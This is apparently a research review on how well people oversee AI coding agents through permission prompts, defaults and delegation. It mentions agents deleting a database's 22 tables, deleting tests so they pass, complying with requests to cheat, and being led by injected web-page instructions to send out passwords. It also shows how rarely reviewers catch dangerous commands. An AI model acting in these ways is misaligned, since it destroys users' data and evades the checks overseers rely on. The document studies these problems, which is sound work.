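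*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) provides evidence on how well people catch errors in suggestions. Experts labelled medical text and could accept a suggested label with one click. When the system had marked the right passage but given it the wrong label, the median user accepted the suggestion 17 per cent of the time. Most users accepted between 10 and 20 per cent of the wrong labels, but one accepted only 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. The study had no comparison group that needed several clicks to accept, so we can't tell how many of these errors the single click caused.

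An agent may also accept a default on the operator's behalf. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on web pages with 16 manipulative designs, including preselected settings that assume consent. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, or they prioritised finishing the task. Human supervision helped, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and they still missed some of the designs.

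### Feeling responsible for what one left alone

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less harshly than the same harm caused by action. Jachimowicz and colleagues did not test it as an explanation for the effect of defaults. If people also judge themselves this way, an operator who lets a countdown run out should feel less responsible than one who presses "approve". The bias would not obviously reduce felt responsibility in someone who presses Enter on a highlighted "yes", because that person has acted.

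No published experiment seems to have compared how responsible people feel for an outcome they left at its default with how responsible they feel for the same outcome when they actively chose it. The closest one concerns generosity. In *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, participants chose between a split of 90 to 10 in their own favour and one that gave 70 to each side. One option was the default, and the experimenters varied whether participants had to act for it to take effect or could do nothing. This separates the effect of passivity from the effect of having a default. The results gave no evidence that people are more selfish when they can be selfish by doing nothing.

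The experiment measured choices, so it is only indirect evidence about felt responsibility. If people expected to feel much less guilty about a selfish outcome they had merely allowed, some should have taken advantage of that, so the result counts somewhat against a strong omission effect, at least for small sums of money and an outcome participants knew in advance. Operators usually don't know what the default will do. In a direct test, researchers would show two groups the same command. One group would press "approve", and a timer would approve it for the other. The researchers would then tell both groups that the database was gone and ask how responsible they felt.

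### A drone with six, four, two or one selectable action

The drone study mentioned earlier measured felt responsibility directly, but it varied how many answers were available, not which one was the default. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone and its sensor readings. Near the end of each video, a sound announced an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable.

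In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), every action in the tenth round led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with statements about what they had caused and known.

Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. A larger test statistic, H, means stronger evidence of a difference.

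| Measure | H | p |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | < .001 |
| Having caused it or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | < .001 |
| Having understood or foreseen it | 18.56 | < .001 |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | < .01 |
| Decision accuracy, first nine rounds | 128.88 | < .001 |
| Decision time | 28.79 | < .001 |

Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not reliably differ from one another. The effect is large, with group membership accounting for roughly a third of the variation in the ranked answers (H divided by the number of participants minus one ≈ 0.36).

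The one-action group was also the only one that decided more accurately, which was almost inevitable because its single available action was always right in the rounds that counted. The accuracy result therefore reflects the AI system far more than the people. It also provides no evidence about the catch rate, because no round let a participant save the drone by refusing a bad recommendation.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the crash in the final round. Participants whose screens offered several actions still felt more responsible for it, and they agreed more with false statements such as "I could have prevented the drone from crashing", though they couldn't have known these were false when they chose.

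The low ratings may also partly reflect what participants had seen in earlier rounds. The one-action group had seen the system's only available action succeed every time, so the tenth drone's crash was the first failure they saw. Participants in the other groups had already caused crashes by choosing wrongly in some rounds, and had grown used to explaining crashes by their own mistakes. An experiment that varied the number of options while keeping past success equal would separate the effect of this history from the effect of having only one option.

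It is also unclear whether these participants held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between groups. The results section also reports no change for the developer, but it reports a reliable difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions. By the same calculation as before, this difference accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and the paper says that the one-action group's ratings "varied more", not whether they were higher or lower. The study therefore suggests that people without a choice took less responsibility themselves, but it doesn't establish whom they held responsible instead.

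Participants almost never rejected every action. They did so 22 times in the one-action group, 11 times with two actions, 6 with four and 11 with six, out of about 700 decisions in each group. These counts add up to 50, but the discussion section gives 44 out of 2,800. The overall rate is below 2 per cent either way. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting everything was a "pseudo-choice" because it could not save the drone.

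Participants with one action also reported less autonomy (H = 38.35) and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions, although it demanded less of them than of those with four or six. The gap in autonomy was small after the first round and larger later. Faas and colleagues found that, among people with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately, though deciding well could just as easily have made them feel autonomous.

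### When "reject" is a real choice

A permission prompt offers "yes" and "no", but it is closer in structure to the one-action condition than to the two-action condition, because participants in the one-action condition could also accept or reject the single proposal. The important difference is what happens after a rejection. Participants who rejected everything left the drone to crash, whereas rejecting a database command normally leaves the database unchanged.

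Refusal is a real choice for an operator who recognises a command as destructive, even if the agent stops working altogether. If the developer in the Prisma example had refused, they would have lost some time and left the schema unfixed, but they would have kept 22 tables.

Most refusals would have to come from operators who are merely unsure, and the time and effort that refusing takes matter much more to them. Suppose a migration command has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying ten hours of work, an expected loss of six minutes. Refusing is worthwhile if it takes the operator one minute. If it means spending half an hour writing the migration by hand, approving is the sensible decision on those figures. An operator who doesn't know how to write the migration may not be able to finish the job after refusing, and so has little real choice even though "No" is on the screen.

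People seem to weigh decisions this way. In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people made animated sketches with an AI system that proposed layouts and movements. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five of them corrected at least one, and the researchers concluded that participants intervened when the improvement seemed worth the effort. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it means a high approval rate, such as the 93 per cent that Anthropic reports for permission prompts, can't by itself show that operators have no real choice.

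Designers decide whether refusing an action stops the agent's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a prompt and lets the agent continue. In an illustrative snapshot of internal Codex use from OpenAI, a reviewing model denied seven actions. The agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The sample is very small, and a model refused the actions rather than a user, but it shows that an agent can often continue after a refusal. By contrast, gabrielvaz reports that the prompt in Happy left the agent stuck whichever answer the user chose.

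Nobody has tested how these differences affect operators' felt responsibility. The drone results suggest that operators who regard "reject" as useless will feel less responsible for what they approve, and that one workable alternative, such as running the command on a copy of the database first, might change this. But adding options only to make operators feel responsible is risky. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to supply pseudo-choices, and in their final round, people given several useless actions felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. An employer that added such buttons to an approval screen would create a moral crumple zone in which operators willingly took the blame.

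Even an easy and effective "no" button helps little if the operator, like the developer in the Prisma example, sees no reason to press it.

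## Instructions and prompts that hide consequences

In the Prisma example, the danger was hidden because the instruction named only a goal and the prompt showed a command without its effect. A vague instruction may let people benefit from something they would rather not ask for openly. When a prompt keeps operators from seeing a harm, however, they have no reason to feel responsible for it until it happens.

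### Leaving the means to the machine

People cheat more through a machine when they don't have to tell it explicitly to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, with a die-roll task used in hundreds of studies of honesty. All participants watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every pip they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

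In Study 1, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them. The program had one of three interfaces:

| Who reports | What the participant does | What counts as honest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reports each roll | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Program following rules | States which number to report for each face of the die | All six rules are truthful | About 75% |
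| Program trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports | The accurate set | About 50% |
| Program with a goal dial | Picks one of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The "maximize accuracy" end | About 15% |

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people but let those with a program choose whether to use it. About half used it, whichever interface they had, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as people who had no choice.

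In their main comparison, Köbis and colleagues grouped self-reporting with explicit rules and compared them with the examples and the dial. The odds of honesty were 12.6 times higher in the first group in Study 1 and 20.1 times higher in Study 2. Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences they describe. In Study 1, about 85 per cent of people in the first group were honest, compared with 32 per cent in the second.

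The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules. Someone who tells a program to report every two as a six can hardly pretend not to know what will happen, so vague instructions can't explain all of the cheating. Perhaps people find it easier to set a rule once than to lie repeatedly.

The 15 per cent figure partly reflects the design of the dial. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people choosing at random would have picked it. Participants weren't choosing at random, since between a third and a half of them chose "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of the share of honest people. But in the 15 per cent figure, someone who moved the dial one notch, for about four extra cents, is counted as a cheat just like someone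 who took all 25 cents.

### Deniability and what people feel

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. People who give the machine explicit rules have to state the lie, while those who give it a goal can collect the money and leave the lying to the machine. This gives them plausible deniability, even if only to themselves. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with asking them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

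A developer can do something similar by telling an agent to get the tests passing before a deadline. The agent might fix the bug or delete the tests that expose it. Either way, the developer meets the deadline without having asked the agent to delete anything. Keeping records would only partly help. Rahwan points out that a log containing "maximize my profit" can't show whether the user meant it innocently or as a veiled request to cheat.

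The experiments don't show that people with the dial felt less responsible, although that explanation is attractive. At the end of Study 1, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about the bonus and how responsible they felt for the choices made in the task. The researchers collected similar ratings in the later studies and report that they "did not find any clear interpretation". They inferred the lower moral cost from participants' choices.

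A follow-up experiment casts doubt on one version of the explanation. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the same seven-point dial and let half of them preview what the program would report at each setting. Separately, they labeled the dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" for half the participants, and from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" for the rest.

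The preview did not make participants more honest, although it should have if people with the dial cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, which is not a reliable difference (p = .294). Participants did use the preview. They tried an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 among people without it, and they predicted the program's reports more accurately.

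Changing the labels had a much larger effect. The average setting fell from 4.80 with "profit" to 3.56 with "cheating", and the most common choice moved from the most dishonest setting to the most honest one. People seem to have been willing to cheat knowingly as long as it wasn't labeled cheating. With the neutral labels, they cheated more but rated themselves as more honest.

This supports a narrower form of deniability, in which people avoid the description of what they are doing rather than the facts, but it doesn't establish a change in felt responsibility. Engelmann and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about the program's reports and about their bonus. The ratings were low in every group, and neither the preview nor the labels changed them. Participants could gain only 25 pence, so they may have felt too little guilt for any interface to reduce.

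Both experiments involve people who profit from the wrongdoing. Most operators who approve a harmful command gain nothing from the harm and would stop it if they saw it. The preview's failure is therefore weak evidence against showing consequences in permission prompts, which are meant to inform these operators.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Developers normally instruct coding agents in sentences, and people requested cheating much less often this way than with the dial. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a machine agent, which was initially OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants later reported that they had wanted some cheating in about 25 per cent of the instructions. This is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rates with training examples or the dial. GPT-4 classified 26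 per cent of the instructions as requests for cheating, and human raters classified 40 per cent that way.

People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to (p = .12). A later study using a tax game found a small difference. The 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers, then wrote instructions for declaring it, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human to declare 85.0 per cent. Raters who read the instructions saw no difference between the two sets.

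In these results, how people had to express a request made far more difference to their honesty than who received it. This counts against the simple claim that people lose their scruples when they delegate to AI. People can be as vague in a text box as with a dial, but they have to choose the words, and that may be enough to make them think about the dishonesty.

The text instructions in these studies were also simpler than what developers write. Participants had watched a video of the machine carrying out honest, partly honest and fully dishonest instructions, and the only open decision was which numbers to report. An instruction like "Fix the schema" leaves dozens of decisions open, most of which the developer hasn't thought of. A developer who overlooks those decisions doesn't know what they have authorised, which is different from avoiding blame.

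Human agents were also more likely than the language models to refuse to cheat. When told to cheat fully, people complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The newest models in that comparison date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. Still, a human agent may refuse, which gives whoever delegates to one some protection from their own bad instructions, regardless of how responsible they feel.

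### Who gets the blame afterwards

Economists studied delegation to human intermediaries well before AI agents existed. Engelmann and colleagues cite three of these experiments as evidence that indirect harm attracts less blame. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), people deciding whether to keep or share money could hire someone else to decide, and the recipients ended up with less. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) added punishment. People who delegated an unfair decision received less punishment than people who made it themselves, and much of the punishment fell on the delegate. Oexl and Grossman then removed the intermediary's power to choose a fair outcome. Blame still shifted to the intermediary, which extends the 2012 result to harsher conditions but does not exactly repeat it.

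That intermediary's position resembles a moral crumple zone. But all of these findings concern what people did with money or how others punished them, not how responsible they felt. Someone may escape punishment and still feel responsible, or may delegate a decision to avoid being punished for it.

Judgements of AI users follow a similar pattern. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a case in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system hacked bank accounts. Observers rated the user's blame at 49.7 out of 100 when the user had named only the goal, and at 86.7 when the user had also told the system to hack the accounts. With that instruction, the AI's blame fell from 73.7 to 47.4.

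The second user had also asked for a crime, so the gap may overstate how much being vague reduces blame. A user who gives detailed, harmless instructions that go wrong might get much less blame than one who says "make money" and doesn't care how. In a third version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, and the user's blame was almost the same as when the user had named the goal (49.4). So observers apparently gave little weight to an innocent goal.

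An AI intermediary may absorb slightly less blame than a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated how much responsibility for a choice lay with the adviser rather than the person who followed the advice. When the choice was selfish, they gave a human adviser 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7, a reliable but tiny difference.

People also assign themselves more responsibility when they imagine working with an AI than with a human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine that they and a teammate had processed bank loans and that the team's work had discriminated against applicants. Participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if the teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a human. The difference was about ten points in two later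 studies that also asked people about their own responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and they argue that this leaves the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision.

The studies compared two kinds of partner, so they can't show whether people feel more or less responsible than they would have felt working alone. The result therefore need not contradict the idea that a machine dilutes responsibility. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan in advance), and the participants only imagined the error. Still, the result fits Grigorev's case better than the blame-shifting experiments do, since he blamed himself and not Claude.

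### What a command leaves out

Even an operator who wants to take responsibility may not be able to tell from a prompt what an action will do. For example, an agent might ask for approval to run `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f cleanup.sql`. This command runs the statements in `cleanup.sql` on the database whose address is stored in `DATABASE_URL`, but the prompt shows neither the statements nor the address. An operator could understand the command and still not know whether it will delete temporary records from a test copy or a thousand customers' orders from the shop's live database.

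Reviewing the agent's code afterwards won't necessarily reveal the damage, because a code review shows only what changed in the project's files. In the July incident, the lost tables were in a database outside those files. A reviewer could have read every changed line, found a correct repair to the schema and approved it without learning that all 22 tables were gone. Similarly, `terraform destroy` deletes running infrastructure but leaves the configuration files unchanged.

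Reading can be harmful too. When an agent opens a file of passwords, the file doesn't change, but the passwords become part of the text the agent is working with. If the agent has also read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, those instructions may lead it to send the passwords elsewhere, even if the code has no flaws.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether developers who are careful with code are also careful with an agent's actions. The researchers surveyed developers who use coding agents and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and hurried answers. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action, such as installing software, reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review.

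Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference is not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the interval is wide, so careful code reviewers could still be considerably more careful about actions than the other developers.

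How worrying this is depends on the actions being approved. The 61 per cent includes developers who approved only one of the seven types of action without close review, and some of those approvals will have been sensible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action, and they treat it as a habit, not a mistake. Across all respondents, the share who often approved without close review was highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36 per cent). It was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21 per cent), though approvals of that kind are harder to excuse.

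Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. We can't tell what causes it, but general awareness would be of limited use at the prompt anyway, because a developer may know that agents sometimes delete databases and still not recognise that the command on the screen is about to delete one.

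Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious developers might also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize sensitive actions. When asked why they interrupt their agents, 65 per cent of respondents mentioned a misunderstood task and 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstood tasks, or harder to notice.

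The survey relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits, so it contains no catch rate. Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 per cent worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. These developers still cared about the outcome and expected blame for work they had only partly understood, as people in a moral crumple zone might. But these questions were about code, and the survey did not ask how responsible developers felt for the commands they had approved. Only 20 per cent said they logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would struggle to reconstruct what they had allowed.

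### Distance from the people affected

A prompt can also name the right database but leave out the people who depend on it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, raised a related concern about military software in a 2004 paper, *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design*. She used "moral buffer" to mean a layer between people and the results of their actions that lets them distance themselves ethically and feel less accountable. Her example was the screen through which an operator directs a weapon. Cummings was arguing about design and did not measure how operators felt.

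Abraham Rutchick and colleagues later used ladybugs to test how distance affects behaviour. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how 317 students each received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. They had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from elsewhere and watched by video. The remote students killed more, though the machine was fake and the ladybugs survived.

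Whether the remote students thought the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country made little difference. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who killed more insects also reported fewer negative emotions. But people who were less bothered to begin with would probably have killed more, so this doesn't show that distance dulled the students' feelings. The experiment seems to have no published direct replication.

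The remote students could see and hear the machine and knew exactly what pressing the control would do. The experiment therefore separates the effect of distance from the effect of ignorance, and it suggests that full information doesn't make up for being elsewhere. An operator at a permission prompt is usually both distant and poorly informed. But nearly every operator is far from the people who use the database, whatever the prompt looks like, so physical distance can't explain why one prompt would make an operator feel more responsible than another.

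Research on moral judgement gives mixed support to the wider idea:

- Harm as a by-product. In 2002 Royzman and Baron found that people judge an action as more moral if the harm is a side effect than if the action produces it directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues, in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, replicated this in two preregistered studies, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people online.
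- Physical distance. PsyPost's *physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports two recent studies in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Guilt and other emotions were weaker when the victim seemed farther away, even if the action stayed the same.
- Distance in time and between people. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated earlier work on how distance affects judgements of right and wrong. FORRT's *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* classes the outcome as mixed. They found the expected effect of social distance but no systematic effect of distance in time.

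The first of these findings is the most relevant to agents, because much of the damage they do is a side effect, like the loss of the tables in the Prisma incident. People might judge a developer who approved a command with a destructive side effect more leniently than one who approved a deletion. These studies don't show whether developers would be equally lenient with themselves, because participants were judging other people's actions.

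The replication also found no evidence that moral judgements soften steadily as events become more remote in time. It therefore gives no reason to assume that an operator will feel less responsible for damage three hours after an instruction than for damage three seconds after it.

A prompt can mention the people an action affects, though it can't bring the operator closer to them. "Run migration" and "delete the order history of 1,200 customers" may describe the same action. Engelmann and colleagues' labels changed people's choices when the facts stayed the same, which suggests that the second description might make an operator hesitate even if they already knew what the command would do. It would also help operators who didn't know.

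## Repeated permission prompts and the loss of attention

A prompt that names the customers whose orders a command will delete helps only if the operator reads it. Operators may see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and two well-studied effects suggest that they will miss some of the harmful ones. The first is habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Research on both effects measures people's attention or the share of targets they catch, not how responsible they feel.

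### Habituation and rarity

*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of habituation in which 22 people lay in a brain scanner and viewed 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots from programs such as Word. Each image appeared six times, in random order, and participants pressed a key to indicate whether they often came across such an image. Activity in many brain areas, including those that process images, fell steadily from the first showing to the sixth. Activity rose in two areas that tend to be more active when attention drifts, and the researchers interpret this rise as a sign of mind wandering.

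Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screenshots in a few brain areas, including one linked to anticipating something bad, but the response to both faded at about the same rate. An alarming design might therefore draw more attention to a permission prompt at first and still lose it with repetition. Participants had nothing to approve or refuse, so the study did not measure how often people catch requests they should refuse.

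The low-prevalence effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the routine caseload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1 per cent of all the cases the radiologists read were cancers. The group missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, at 50 per cent prevalence, they missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the researchers could hardly have raised prevalence to 50 per cent in a working clinic without anyone noticing.

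Rarity seems to change how readily people report a target more than how well they can recognise one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high.

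The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Operators rarely get such explicit feedback. But dozens of times a day, they approve a command and the work continues normally, which they may take as confirmation that approving was correct.

### One dangerous command in each session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most direct test of attention to permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also had a model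 review the same commands automatically, as in auto mode.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Automatic review blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that automatic review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that automatic review allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Automatic review blocked the command | Automatic review allowed the command |
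|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that automatic review blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Together, the testers and automatic review would have caught 943 commands, six more than automatic review alone.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while automatic review's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late, details that would help rule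 this out.

Habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83 per cent of the time. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. Others may not have worried because no database of their own was at risk and they could reasonably assume the organisers had made the environment safe. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, so the catch rate in ordinary work could also be lower than 13.6 per cent. We can't tell from the experiment which of these influences was stronger.

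It is also unclear how many testers would have recognised the danger if they had read the prompt carefully, since someone who doesn't understand a shell command may approve it even after close reading. Anthropic's article calls the testers "professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Anthropic gives no reading times or reasons for approving, so the result is evidence about the catch rate and only indirectly about attention.

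Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product. Willison finds automatic review more sensible than constant prompts, but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Still, the catch rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that correcting for moderate flaws in the experiment's design would not make permission prompts look dependable. The experiment provides no evidence about felt responsibility, because Anthropic does not report asking about it.

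### A game with many more threats

People did far better in a timed browser game that asked them to approve or refuse an agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Players missed only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer. These are probably the closest match to Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands.

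The rarity of threats at work should explain part of this difference. If 34 per cent of commands are threats, a reviewer who refuses only commands that are more likely to be harmful than harmless needs evidence from the command itself that favours harm by about two to one (66 divided by 34). If one command in a hundred is a threat, the evidence has to favour harm by 99 to one. A reviewer who considers a lost database much worse than a delay would refuse on weaker evidence in both cases, but would still need about 50 times stronger evidence in the second. A suspicious command that is worth refusing in the game may therefore be worth approving at work.

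This reasoning can't justify approving `rm -rf /`, because anyone who reads and understands the command has overwhelming evidence that it is dangerous. But when dangerous commands are rare, people may also stop looking sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which observers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. At a permission prompt, giving up the search early would mean approving the command after a glance.

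A tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones had seen one threat in 51 prompts, or just under 2 per cent. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that detection can fall steeply when targets are rare, based on millions of trials from a phone game about airport security. Each tenfold drop in a target's frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It raised the radiologists' miss rate by 18 percentage points, but the testers' miss rate for Anthropic's dangerous commands was about 75 points higher than the players' rate for the game's obviously destructive ones. Wauters's players also knew that threats were coming, only had to judge commands, and lost points for mistakes, while the testers had coding work to do and no warning. To measure how much rarity contributes, an experiment would have to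 vary the share of threats while keeping the task and instructions the same.

The game also shows that people can miss information already on the screen. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project's settings. The log above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 64.7 per cent of the time. Time pressure in the game probably contributed, but many operators also work in a hurry.

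A high catch rate can come from refusing nearly everything. In the game, 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused `rm -rf dist/` 45 per cent of the time, although it normally clears files that the next build recreates. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so we can't separate how well they recognised danger from how willing they were to refuse anything.

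### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use; it had earlier reported 93 per cent. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1 per cent of requests during one week of interactive sessions in its command-line version. Kiro asked before 15.8 per cent of tool calls, so users refused roughly one tool call in 220. Both companies published these figures when promoting automatic review, and Anthropic thinks its figure suggests that many users approve by reflex.

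A perfectly careful operator could produce the same approval rate. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless prompts the operator refuses, and *m* the share of harmful prompts the operator misses. Then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*.

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the operator refuses 3 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent is taking the wrong approach. The approval rate is 96.9 per cent if the operator catches every harmful command and 97.0 per cent if they catch none. When harm is this rare, the approval rate gives almost no information about what share of harmful commands the operator catches. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

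Approval rates also leave out many of the least patient operators. In the Kiro sample, 13.4 per cent of sessions started with a setting that runs tools without approval, and people who use that setting contribute few or no approvals.

Some operators approve harmful commands because the prompt, like the earlier one for `cleanup.sql`, doesn't show what will run. Reading such a prompt more closely would not reveal the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analyses at least partly to uninformative prompts, such as one for `python3 setup.py`.

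Operators describe a mixture of care and inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar: "So after that, I stopped caring".

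More than three-quarters of those respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the testers' catch rate, unless the testers differed from these volunteers or people overestimate their own care. Operators who have stopped reading requests also won't notice that one is a deletion, so they won't know to check it more carefully.

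Tracking the same reviewers over time is more informative than measuring a single approval rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 per cent in the second. With reviews grouped by experience, approvals rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

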